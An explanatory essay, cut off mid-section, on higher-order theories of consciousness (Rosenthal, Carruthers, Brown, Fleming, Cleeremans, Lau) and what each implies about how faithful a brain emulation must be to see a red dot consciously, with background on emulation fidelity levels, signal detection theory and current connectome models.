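# Higher-order theories of consciousness and the fidelity of brain emulations

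## First-order states, higher-order representations and brain emulation

Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state, such as seeing a colour or feeling a pain, is conscious when the mind that has the state also represents itself as having it. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings. Nobody has built one of a human brain, but suppose engineers copy a person's brain into a computer, attach a camera and show it a red dot, and the copy reports a red dot. Which parts of the copy must work for it to see the dot consciously, and how closely must those parts match the original?

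Most higher-order theorists think that the human brain represents its own states in the prefrontal cortex. If consciousness depends on the function this region performs rather than on the particular cells that perform it, a copy of the brain might be conscious without reproducing every neuron. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what "conscious" and "copy" mean.

### Perceiving without being aware of it

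In one ordinary sense, a person is conscious when awake, as opposed to asleep or in a coma. The question about the red dot concerns another sense, which applies to single mental states. A state is conscious in this sense if it has a subjective feel, so that there is something it is like to be in it. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. An emulation could be conscious in the first sense, with its cortex cycling between sleep-like and waking activity, and we would still not know whether the red dot looks like anything to it.

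A first-order state represents something in the world or the body, such as a red dot or tissue damage. A higher-order representation, or metarepresentation, represents one of the system's own mental states. In the copied brain, activity that represents a red dot slightly left of centre is first-order. The belief that there is a red dot on the card is also first-order, because it is about the card. A representation with the content "I am seeing a red dot" is higher-order, because it is about the seeing.

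First-order states can apparently occur without higher-order representations of them. Most drivers have "come to" after miles of conversation or daydreaming, with no awareness of the bends they took or the obstacles they avoided. They must have been seeing the road, or they would have crashed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Armstrong used this case in 1968 to show that perception can be unconscious.

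The example is suggestive but inconclusive, because the driver may have seen the road consciously, at the edge of attention, and forgotten it at once. Clinical cases are harder to explain this way. In blindsight, people with damage to part of the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in the matching part of the visual field. Yet they do remarkably well when asked to guess whether an X or an O is there, and they can reach for objects in the blind area with about 80 per cent of normal accuracy or better. Another patient, D.F., cannot tell an experimenter which way a slot is tilted, but posts a letter through it almost as well as anyone. Some philosophers still dispute that these are unconscious perceptions. Fred Dretske doubted that such states are detailed enough to count as perceptions, and others, including Ned Block, have defended the view that they are phenomenally conscious states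 to which the patient has no access.

Higher-order theorists take the cases at face value and explain them with the transitivity principle, which holds that a conscious state is a state one is aware of being in. The driver saw the bend but was not aware of seeing it. Their main opponents, first-order theorists, think that a sufficiently detailed percept is conscious once it is available to guide thought and action, even if the person does not represent the percept itself.

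The principle needs a restriction on how the awareness comes about. Someone might conclude, after a session with a psychiatrist, that they want to kill their boss. They are now aware of the wish, but only by inference, and it may still not feel like anything. Higher-order theorists therefore require awareness that does not rest on conscious inference. They disagree about whether this awareness is a thought or something closer to perception, and whether it must actually occur or only be ready to occur.

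### Functional role and multiple realisability

A state's functional role consists of what normally causes it and what it does in combination with other states. Tissue damage, for example, causes pain, and pain makes a person pull the injured hand away, guard it and want the feeling to stop. Higher-order theorists explain consciousness in terms of the content and causal role of representations. The first step of their explanation uses mental notions such as thought and awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the search for brain mechanisms as a second step, which many higher-order theorists also favour.

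An explanation of that kind allows for multiple realisability, the possibility that different physical mechanisms produce the same mental state. Similarly, a program can run an old console's games on a laptop by tracking what is in the console's memory and what its processor does with it, without simulating the voltages in the original chips. The game is still the same, but whether consciousness is like the game in this respect is contested.

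In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that a copy that behaves like a particular person, and can even do that person's job, requires no strong metaphysical assumption. They argue that a copy with subjective experience does require one, which is multiple realisability. That assumption leaves open how detailed the copy must be. A conscious state that could run on silicon might still need a model of every ion channel, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave a neuron.

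### Emulation, simulation and fidelity

Engineers use "simulation" for a model that reproduces what a system does, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces how the system does it, at some chosen level of description. Sandberg and Bostrom give the difference a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O its output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t)).

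The rule f determines how the brain's state changes from one moment to the next, and g determines the behaviour that state produces. A model has its own states and rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if, from a similar starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f when the model's states are mapped one-to-one onto the brain's.

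Requiring an emulation to match the original brain's behavior exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The emulation would then do something the original might have done, though perhaps not what it actually did.

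A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

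Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the original brain, in behaviour or in internal detail. One kind of match can be close when the other is almost absent. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three co-authors at the University of Washington joined the wiring of a nematode worm to a mechanical model of a fruit fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's network. Because the worm has no legs, they used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to fit a second, artificial network that turned the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a fly, so its behavioural fidelity was high, but it was worthless as a model of a fly's nervous system. The copied brain's report of a red dot has the same weakness as evidence. A correct report shows that something in the machine links the camera to the words, but it gives very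 little evidence about whether the copy also represents its own seeing.

### Levels of detail

"Internal detail" can mean anything from whole brain regions to atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. Level 1 is ordinary AI software with no neurons in it, and level 2 treats each brain region as one module. Levels 3 to 10 run from neuron populations to single molecules, and each includes the detail of the level before it and adds more. Level 11 goes down to quantum interactions.

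| Level | Name | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections |
| 4 | Spiking network | Individual firing, and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in separate compartments of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
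| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | Protein complexes | How proteins have assembled |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes lie inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |

At level 3, the copy's response to the red dot is a set of average firing rates. At level 4, it is a pattern of individually timed spikes, and at level 5 the model also computes the currents that produce each spike. A coarser level needs less computing power but more understanding, because an engineer who wants to replace a brain region with a module has to know what the region computes.

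A coarse model works only where large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale details, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers meet this condition because one can follow a program's logic without tracking the electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies affect the flow at every scale. In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the chemistry, or less probably at the level of minicolumns, which are small groups of cortical neurons. However, stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's sensory decision, which is some evidence that small-scale details do affect large-scale behaviour. If there is no separation at any level above atoms, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

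An informal poll at the 2007 workshop found a consensus that emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The poll is old and small. Because the workshop deliberately left philosophy of mind aside, the answers concern what it takes to reproduce a brain's activity and behaviour, not what consciousness requires.

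Detail can be necessary for two reasons, which the poll does not separate. The requirement is constitutive if the detail is part of what consciousness consists in. It is instrumental if engineers must copy the detail only because they have no other way to get the right result. For example, if ion channels matter only because nobody can predict a neuron's firing without modelling them, the requirement is instrumental, and engineers might one day be able to drop it. Sandberg and Bostrom also allow that an emulation might use different levels of detail in different parts of the brain, so the visual system could be emulated at level 5 and the prefrontal areas at level 3.

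### Which brains researchers can model now

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published the first map of its wiring in 1986. Models that join the wiring to a simulated body now reproduce simple behaviour such as the worm's zigzag crawl. But nobody has managed to emulate the activity of the neurons themselves, as Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* He concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests one reason. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the signal spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses.

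In larval zebrafish, researchers can record activity across roughly 80 per cent of the brain and have modelled particular circuits, including one that controls eye movements. Wiring maps are furthest along in the fruit fly. A map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026, contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Within days, people online had "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and found that most had no full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single music track and made little use of what the fly saw. A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but omits the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical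 properties of the cells, which modellers have to guess or fit.

Models that rely on guesswork can still reproduce some of what a brain does. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in a model of the fly's brain identical properties and scaled all its connections by one constant, and the model still displayed simple behaviours. A newer project links a map of the fly's nerve cord to all 96 leg muscles of a digital body. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reported from the 2026 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience that when the researchers cued the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that of living flies. Unlike the worm-fly hybrid's walking, this comparison tests the model's internal activity.

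Mammals are much further off. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) and American partners announced a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the Allen Institute, the model tracks ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each neuron. This level of detail corresponds roughly to level 5. But the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, so most of the model's synapses cannot be copies of those in any actual mouse, and its fidelity to an individual is so far limited. Researchers expect a full mouse wiring map to take another 10 to 15 years.

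Feasibility studies have simulated networks approaching the size of the human brain, but with heavily simplified neurons. A synapse-level map of the brain's 86 billion neurons is far beyond present techniques and budgets, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*. The copy that looks at the red dot is therefore a thought experiment and will probably remain one for some time. The small brains that researchers model best do not help much with it, because worms, flies and fish have no prefrontal cortex.

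### Sensory and prefrontal cortex

In humans, signals from the eyes travel through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. Neurons there respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular place and angle. Areas further along respond to colour, motion, shapes and faces, and hearing and touch have their own areas. These areas form the sensory cortex, and most first-order perceptual states depend on it. Damage to it can impair some kinds of perception and spare others. D.F., the patient with the letter and the slot, can no longer perceive shape but has kept nearly all of her perception of colour and texture, and sometimes recognises a banana by its yellow colour.

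The prefrontal cortex lies at the front of the frontal lobes, ahead of the areas that control movement. It receives information from all the senses, mostly after the sensory areas have processed it, and sends signals back to those areas. Neuroscientists connect it with holding information in mind, planning, choosing between actions and judging one's own performance.

Higher-order theorists look to the prefrontal cortex because whatever represents the visual system's states has to receive signals from that system and affect what people believe and say about their own experience. The prefrontal cortex has the connections for both. It is also involved in judging one's own performance, which is close to representing one's own states. Researchers dispute how well the human evidence supports this view. The transitivity principle also doesn't specify a location, so one could accept it and place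 the higher-order representations elsewhere in the brain, or in a system with no cortex.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Sensory signals are noisy. Visual neurons fire a little even when there is nothing to see, and the same faint red dot produces a stronger response at some times than at others. Any mechanism that uses these signals, whether to detect a dot or to assess whether a perception is reliable, has to separate signal from noise and will sometimes make mistakes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research, uses two numbers to describe how well such a mechanism performs.

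We can plot two bell-shaped curves of equal width over a horizontal axis showing the strength of the visual system's response. The left-hand curve shows how often each strength occurs when there is no dot, and the right-hand curve shows how often it occurs when there is one. The curves overlap in the middle, where a response could have come from either. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in units of the noise, which is the standard deviation of either curve. The criterion is a vertical line that can be placed anywhere along the axis. The mechanism accepts any response to the right of it as a dot and rejects any response to the left.

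If the noise curve peaks at 0 and the curve for real dots peaks at 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, then d′ is 2. With the criterion halfway between the peaks, at 1, the mechanism accepts 84 per cent of real dots and wrongly accepts noise 16 per cent of the time. If the criterion moves up to 3, the mechanism wrongly accepts noise only about one time in a thousand, but it accepts only 16 per cent of real dots. Moving the criterion does not change d′, because the two curves stay where they are.

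A loss of sensitivity produces a different pattern of errors. If the noise doubles while the peaks stay where they are, d′ falls to 1. Even with the criterion back at the halfway point, the mechanism then accepts 69 per cent of real dots and mistakes noise for a dot 31 per cent of the time. Moving the criterion can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A copied brain could miss the red dot because its signals are too noisy or because its criterion is too high, and an engineer would need to count false alarms as well as missed dots to tell which fault to repair.

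## What each higher-order theory requires

On any higher-order theory, a copied brain sees the red dot consciously only if it represents its own seeing. The theories differ on what kind of representation is needed, whether it has to be active during the experience, and where in the brain it is. These differences matter to an engineer because some versions require a second system almost as elaborate as vision, while in Stephen Fleming's version the higher-order state is a single variable.

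### Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts

David Rosenthal has defended the best-known version, his higher-order thought theory, since 1986. It holds that a person sees the dot consciously when they have a suitable thought that they are seeing it. *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory* gives the content of such a thought as "I, myself, am seeing red", which does not include the word "conscious". A copied brain would therefore need some concept of seeing but no concept of consciousness.

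The higher-order thought has to be about the thinker. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, include this in the transitivity principle, which says that a person's state is conscious when they are "appropriately aware" that they themselves are in it. If one person somehow became directly aware of another's unconscious jealousy, the jealousy would stay unconscious. Self-reference also helps with Alvin Goldman's objection that a rock does not become conscious when somebody thinks about it, because nobody can be in a rock state the way they can be in a state of seeing. The liver is a harder case, because "I, myself, am metabolising bilirubin" is a thought about oneself and usually true. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that liver states plausibly cannot trigger such thoughts spontaneously. However, engineers could wire an emulation to register its processor temperature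 spontaneously, and the theory would then have to rely on the point that a temperature is not a mental state.

"Appropriately" excludes awareness that rests on conscious inference, such as awareness of a wish uncovered in a session with a psychiatrist. Rosenthal requires only that the awareness seem direct, so he allows unconscious inference. For example, someone might unconsciously notice the spring in their own step, conclude that they are cheerful, and so become consciously cheerful. The theory is therefore fairly tolerant of differences between a copy and its original. The copy could reach the thought "I am seeing red" by a different process from the brain's, as long as it was not aware of that process.

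The thought must also be an assertion, and the person must actually have it. Wondering whether one is seeing red is not enough, and neither is being able to think that one is. The thought is normally unconscious. If it had to be conscious, the person would need a further conscious thought about it, and so on without end. A higher-order thought becomes conscious only in introspection, when the person has a third-order thought about it and attends to their own seeing as well as to the dot.

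Critics doubt that a brain could produce enough higher-order thoughts. Someone looking down on a city from a tower seems to see trees, roads, cars and pedestrians all at once, and each visible detail would need its own thought or a place in one immensely complex thought. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that people take in much of a scene in groups. For example, a dense grove at the edge of vision looks like trees, though no particular tree has much of a distinct appearance. People also overestimate how much detail they see away from the centre of gaze. If this is right, the higher-order part of a copied brain could be much coarser than its visual part.

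### Inner perception and availability

David Armstrong and William Lycan modelled the higher-order representation on perception. They proposed an inner sense that scans the outputs of the other senses and produces a second representation with a content like "seems red". This representation is as fine-grained as the first-order state and does not depend on concepts. Lycan argued that this was necessary because people can experience far more shades than they have concepts for. Defenders of higher-order thought theories reply that comparative concepts, such as "lighter than", are enough to pick out a vast range of shades.

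An inner sense would be hard to copy. Peter Carruthers pointed out that a scanner in the brain would have to detect the physical events that make up an experience and reconstruct the content from them, because it could not detect the experience as such. This would take machinery almost as complex as the visual system. Inner sense also has no obvious organ, and it adds no sensory quality of its own the way sight adds colour. Lycan has since given up the theory. In a 2014 paper with Wesley Sauret, he argued that attention to a first-order state is enough to make a person aware of it, and that attention need not represent the state.

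Carruthers wanted a theory that required neither an inner scanner nor a large number of actual higher-order thoughts. On his dispositional version, a perceptual state is conscious if it is available to cause a higher-order thought about itself, perhaps because it is held in a short-term memory store, even if the thought never occurs. It is hard to see how an unused possibility could affect experience. Carruthers's explanation is that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems can do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a device that turns a camera's picture into patterns of touch on a blind person's back or tongue. At first the wearer feels only tickling. After moving the camera around themselves for a while, they begin to perceive objects approaching through space, although the signals to the skin are of the same kind as before. In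 the same way, a percept of red acquires the additional content "seems red" once the person's "theory of mind", their capacity to attribute mental states, can treat it as a percept.

Rosenthal objects that being disposed to think about something does not make anyone aware of it. Most people could become aware of the feeling in their left foot at any moment, but it does not follow that they were consciously feeling it all along. One possible reply uses an example from Daniel Dennett. People know that wild zebras do not wear overcoats, even though they have never thought about it, so there is a sense of "aware" that requires only a disposition. That sense seems a weak basis for explaining the feel of an experience. Carruthers now defends a first-order theory, although he still thinks the dispositional higher-order theory is better than Rosenthal's.

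Suppose engineers save computing power by leaving the copy's theory-of-mind system idle until somebody asks the copy a question. The copy could still see the dot consciously while the system was idle on the dispositional version, as long as the percept could activate the system, but not on Rosenthal's version.

### One state or two

Rosenthal holds that a higher-order thought makes the first-order state conscious. Brown, in *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*, instead identifies the experience with the higher-order state itself, a "higher-order representation of a representation" (HOROR). When someone consciously sees red, the content of that representation is roughly "I, myself, am having this visual representation of red", and having the representation is having the experience. The first-order state accounts for most of what the person can do, such as telling red things from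 green ones, while the higher-order state accounts for what seeing them is like. This reading of higher-order theory is non-relational, meaning that the experience does not depend on a relation to a real first-order state. It therefore implies that the experience occurs even when the higher-order state has no target.

Weisberg and Rosenthal find it odd that, if Brown is right, there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. They allow that the dispute may be partly verbal. On Brown's view, whether an emulation has experiences depends entirely on whether it has such higher-order representations. He does not claim that a functional copy would have them, because he leaves open whether they depend on some biological feature of the brain. A higher-order theorist can consistently answer either way.

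Uriah Kriegel and Rocco Gennaro instead join the two levels into one complex state. In Gennaro's "wide intrinsicality view", a conscious perception has a part directed at the world and an unconscious thought directed at that part. The state is conscious only if the concepts in the thought at least partly match the perception. Kriegel thinks the self-directed part is itself conscious, as a faint awareness at the edge of attention that accompanies every experience. Gennaro finds no such awareness in his own experience when absorbed in assembling a bookcase. It is hard to know how anyone could settle such a disagreement.

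Both views require more than two states side by side. Kriegel argues that some real psychological process has to integrate them, so that the whole has effects the parts would not have separately. Weisberg and Rosenthal complain that neither philosopher has said what the "glue" is. Until somebody does, an engineer who models vision at one level of detail and the higher-order part at another cannot know whether joining the two models preserves the integration.

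### Awareness as a variable and awareness as learning

In *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, Fleming (2020) models how people arrive at reports such as "I am aware of a red dot", leaving aside whether unreportable states could be conscious. In his model, the brain has hypotheses about what is causing its sensory signals, such as an apple or an orange. Above these is an awareness state, which represents only whether there is any perceptual content. A huge number of perceptual states fall under "present" and very few under "absent", because being aware of an apple differs a good deal from being aware of an orange, while being unaware of one is much like being unaware of the other.

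Let X be the sensory signal, W the perceptual state and A the awareness state. The system works out how probable presence is with Bayes' rule:

P(A | X) ∝ P(A) × Σ P(W | A) P(X | W),

where the sum runs over every perceptual state. Each possible content counts according to how probable it was beforehand and how well it explains the signal. The result gives the probability that something is there, without saying what.

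Suppose two detectors respond to a striped patch, one tuned to right tilts and the other to left tilts. In one of Fleming's illustrations, the detectors' average responses are 7 and 3.5 for a right tilt, 3.5 and 7 for a left tilt, and 3.5 and 3.5 for no patch, all with a standard deviation of 1. Assume that a patch is as likely to be present as absent, and that the two tilts are equally likely. A response of 6 and 6 then makes it 93 per cent probable that a patch is there, but doesn't indicate its tilt. A response of 5 and 3 makes a patch only 17 per cent probable, so the system reports seeing nothing. But if an experimenter makes the system guess the tilt, the same response favours right over left by about 1,100 to 1. This resembles blindsight, and it happens because the system uses one signal to judge both whether a patch is present and which way it tilts.

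The awareness state in this model would take very little computation to emulate, but it is useless without the perceptual model below it. The model does not specify a neural mechanism, but Fleming suggests that groups of neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex may carry the awareness state. He predicts that silencing them could remove reports of awareness while leaving performance intact.

In *Learning to be conscious*, Axel Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues focus on how a brain comes to represent its own states, and argue that it learns to do so. A conscious system is sensitive to its surroundings, as plants and thermostats are, but it is also sensitive to its own sensitivity. It develops this second kind of sensitivity through redescription, in which the brain tries to predict its own activity and so forms new representations of relationships that were previously only implicit in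 its wiring. These representations need not be conscious or conceptual, and they can become automatic with practice. The first-order states must also be sufficiently strong, stable over time and distinct from their competitors.

Cleeremans and colleagues add conditions that the other theorists leave out. The system must keep learning, care about some of its states more than others, and have lived among other agents, because models of other minds help it build a model of its own. A copy of an adult brain would inherit the results of this learning, but a copy with frozen connections could not keep learning, and on this account that could matter. The need for continued learning would favour at least level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, where the model tracks changes at the synapses, over a population model with fixed connections.

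### The prefrontal cortex as an added claim

Like the transitivity principle, these definitions mention no brain region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "prefrontal HOT theory" for higher-order thought theory combined with the hypothesis that the higher-order thoughts occur in the prefrontal cortex and that activity there is essential to conscious states. Kriegel, Rosenthal, Brown and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau have supported a hypothesis of this kind. Gennaro accepts higher-order thought theory but rejects the prefrontal hypothesis.

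Gennaro distinguishes unconscious higher-order thoughts from introspection, which is deliberate attention to one's own mind. He accepts that introspection may need the prefrontal cortex, but ordinary seeing does not involve introspection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his candidates for the unconscious thoughts include parts of the parietal cortex, the region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and the cingulate cortex on the brain's inner surface. Some anatomists count the anterior cingulate as prefrontal, so these candidates may not all lie outside the prefrontal cortex.

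Gennaro rejects the prefrontal location partly because infants and most animals probably lack the relevant prefrontal activity. If all higher-order thoughts were prefrontal, then either infants and most animals would have no experience or the theory that experience requires such thoughts would be false. The argument shows how much the anatomical claim adds to the theory, but wanting infants to be conscious is not evidence about where their thoughts occur. Cleeremans and colleagues consider the prefrontal cortex only a good candidate for the location of metarepresentations, which on their account could exist anywhere in the brain.

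An engineer who copied the prefrontal cortex carefully and the rest of the brain in less detail would therefore be relying on uncertain claims in neuroscience as well as in philosophy. If Gennaro is right, the areas copied in less detail might be exactly those that the copy needs for conscious sight.

### What metarepresentation is often mistaken for

Every theory in the family depends on the difference between representing the world and representing one's own representing. This difference is easy to miss because the brain and most artificial neural networks process signals in stages, and each stage can seem to represent the previous one simply by responding to it. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025) explain in *Meta-representations as representations of processes* why responding is not enough. Suppose a network f turns an image x into a representation y, and a second network g turns y into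 z. Then z = g(f(x)), which is just another representation of the image. If that were enough for metarepresentation, nearly every layer of every network would have it.

Cleeremans and colleagues use three neurons to illustrate metarepresentation. If neuron B fires whenever neuron A does, B indicates A's activity, but a third neuron, C, is needed to represent the relationship between A and B. They quote the psychologist Josef Perner's view that metarepresentations "represent representations as representations". In the copied brain, a late visual area that responds to the dot's shape and position still represents the dot. A metarepresentation would represent the fact that the visual system is representing a dot.

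Global broadcast, which shares a content with many systems at once, is also different from higher-order representation. The visual system could send "red dot, left of centre" to memory, planning and speech, but each would still have information only about the card. Broadcast may be how a percept becomes available to higher-order thought, as on Carruthers's old theory, but then some receiving system has to be able to think about percepts. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest instead that global availability results from redescription.

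Confidence is harder to classify, because psychologists often use confidence ratings as a measure of awareness. Kanai and colleagues point out that a confidence score takes little to produce. Many networks end with a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If a classifier gives "cup" a raw score of 2 and "bowl" a score of 0, softmax yields 0.88 and 0.12. The 0.88 is naturally read as the probability that the picture shows a cup, so it describes the picture. In Fleming's model, confidence about what a stimulus is can also differ from awareness that one is present, as it did with the tilted patch. A number is higher-order only if it represents the system's own state, and that depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

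Verbal self-report is the least reliable sign. A recording can play the sentence "I see a red dot" without representing anything itself. In people, too, speech and experience may be less closely connected than they seem. According to Lundh (2026), whose review shares the title of Joseph LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, LeDoux treats speech and experience as parallel outputs of a single non-conscious mental model. LeDoux is a neuroscientist whose theory is close to the higher-order family. If he is right, a damaged or badly copied brain might lose one output and keep the other.

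### A thermostat, a classifier and an infant

A thermostat's temperature reading is a first-order state in the undemanding sense of *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning*, which attributes such states to any machine that can discriminate between inputs. If the thermostat has a warning light that comes on because the room has failed to warm up, the light carries information about the room. If the thermostat instead has two sensors and the light comes on when they disagree, the light carries information about the thermostat's own readings, and someone might call it a metarepresentation.

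The light still does not meet Perner's standard, because nothing in the device represents the readings as readings of a temperature. The thermostat has no thought about itself and no inner sense, and it has learned nothing about its sensors. A looser standard would include far too many systems. Robert Van Gulick has suggested that higher-order representation might be merely implicit in how states interact, but the usual worry is that any animal that drinks would then implicitly represent its own thirst.

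A classifier with a softmax output fails for the reasons already given. But suppose engineers add a second network that receives the classifier's internal activity and learns to predict when the classifier will be wrong. This resembles models built by Cleeremans's group, in which one network monitors another and learns to evaluate its knowledge. The second network is arguably higher-order, because its output concerns the first network's states. It would not meet Rosenthal's requirement, because it contains no thought that *I* am seeing a cup. It would meet only part of Cleeremans and colleagues' requirement, because the system has no social life and does not care about its states. Theorists who agree about the thermostat could reasonably disagree about this borderline case.

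Some higher-order theories require concepts that infants may lack, though none requires speech. If conscious sight requires the thought "I am seeing green", a six-month-old needs a concept of seeing. Gennaro has proposed that a simple one would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a very simple concept of seeing might mean only having something in one's line of sight, which is a fact about eyes and objects, so the concept would not be higher-order. A richer concept that does refer to a mental state is harder to attribute to an infant. Inner-sense theory and Cleeremans's account avoid this problem because their metarepresentations need no concepts, though a newborn has had little time to learn such metarepresentations.

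### A definition that engineers can build

Kanai and colleagues propose that a metarepresentation represents the process that produces a first-order state. If f is the process that turns an image x into a visual representation f(x), the metarepresentation is M(f), a description of f, rather than g(f(x)), a further transformation of its output. They credit the underlying idea to Cleeremans, whose second-order networks could take in both the inputs and the outputs of the networks they monitored.

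To show that a machine could form such representations, the researchers first trained thousands of small networks. Each learned to compress 256 input values to 16, using patches of data from a single category, either a kind of object in photographs or a kind of sound. The researchers converted the sounds into small image-like grids, so the visual and auditory networks had the same structure and differed only in their learned weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A "meta-network" then took those weights as input and compressed them in two stages to 16 numbers for each first-order network.

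The researchers tested whether those 16 numbers could be used to identify what a network had learned to process. A simple classifier, which compared each network with its ten nearest neighbours, correctly distinguished visual from auditory networks in all 4,100 cases, including networks trained on categories absent from the meta-network's training. When given the raw weights instead, it labelled every network visual. It identified the exact category only 25.4 per cent of the time using the 16 numbers, and 7.85 per cent using the raw weights. The researchers put chance at 10 per cent, although random guessing among all twenty categories would be right 5 per cent of the time.

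The result makes the definition concrete, but what the meta-network represents falls short of "I, myself, am seeing red". It doesn't receive the first-order networks' activity, so it can represent that a network is visual but not what that network is currently responding to. The researchers left activity out to isolate the contribution of the process, and they say that a fuller model should include both. The meta-network also doesn't represent a self that is doing the seeing.

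A brain could not work in quite this way, because one region cannot access the strengths of another region's synapses. Kanai and colleagues suggest that a region might instead learn what a process does by receiving its inputs and outputs together. It is unknown whether any human brain region does this. They cite experiments in which researchers rerouted newborn ferrets' optic nerves to the hearing part of the thalamus. The auditory cortex developed connections similar to those of visual cortex, and the animals later behaved as if they saw the stimuli rather than heard them. This suggests that the pattern of wiring matters more than its location, but it does not show that anything in the ferret represents that pattern.

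The two ways of representing a process have different consequences for a copied brain. Suppose engineers replace its visual system with a module that gives the same outputs for the same inputs but has different internal connections. A metarepresentation learned from inputs and outputs would stay accurate, but one that describes the connections would be wrong unless the engineers changed it too.

### Requirements for an emulation

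The table leaves out Lau's perceptual reality monitoring, which replaces the higher-order thought with a mechanism that classifies sensory signals as reliable or unreliable. The right-hand column gives each theorist's view of location in the brain, which is not part of any of the definitions.

| Theory | What the emulation must contain | Must the higher-order state be active? | Where in the brain |
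|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal, higher-order thought | Assertions that it is itself in a given mental state, with no inference that it is aware of | Yes | Prefrontal cortex, as a hypothesis |
| Armstrong and Lycan, inner sense | A scanner that represents sensory states in fine detail | Yes | Not specified |
| Carruthers, dispositional thought | Sensory states available to a system that can think about them | No | Not specified |
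| Brown, representation of a representation | A representation of itself as having a first-order state | Yes | Prefrontal cortex, as a hypothesis |
| Kriegel, self-representation | One integrated state, part of which represents the rest | Yes | Prefrontal cortex, as a hypothesis |
| Gennaro, wide intrinsicality | A perception and a thought about it with matching concepts, in one complex state | Yes | Mainly parietal, temporoparietal and cingulate areas |
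| Fleming, higher-order state space | A present-or-absent variable above a model of perceptual content | Yes | Open; perhaps prefrontal and parietal cortex |
| Cleeremans, learned redescription | Learned representations of its own first-order states, and continued learning | Yes | Anywhere |

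## How perceptual reality monitoring works

Hakwan Lau's theory, perceptual reality monitoring, holds that a sensory state is conscious when a mechanism called the reality monitor classifies it as a reliable sign of the present world. The monitor sorts sensory signals into reliable perception, noise and activity that the brain has generated itself. Lau set out the theory in his 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, and Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* describes the monitor's inputs and outputs in more detail. The theory doesn't require a thought about oneself, such as "I, myself, am seeing red", and Phillips and Brown, in their review of Lau's book, call it a "de-intellectualized" higher-order theory.

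### Why a brain needs a monitor

Neurons that represent a face also fire when there is no face. Some of this activity is noise, and it can be as strong as the response to an actual face. Memory also produces activity without a stimulus. When people see five objects and then have to remember them for ten seconds while the screen is blank, researchers can still decode the objects and their positions from activity in visual areas. Expectation can activate the neurons for a stimulus before it appears. Michel concludes that people should not form a belief every time these neurons fire. The brain therefore needs a way to distinguish activity that should lead to a belief from similar activity that should not.

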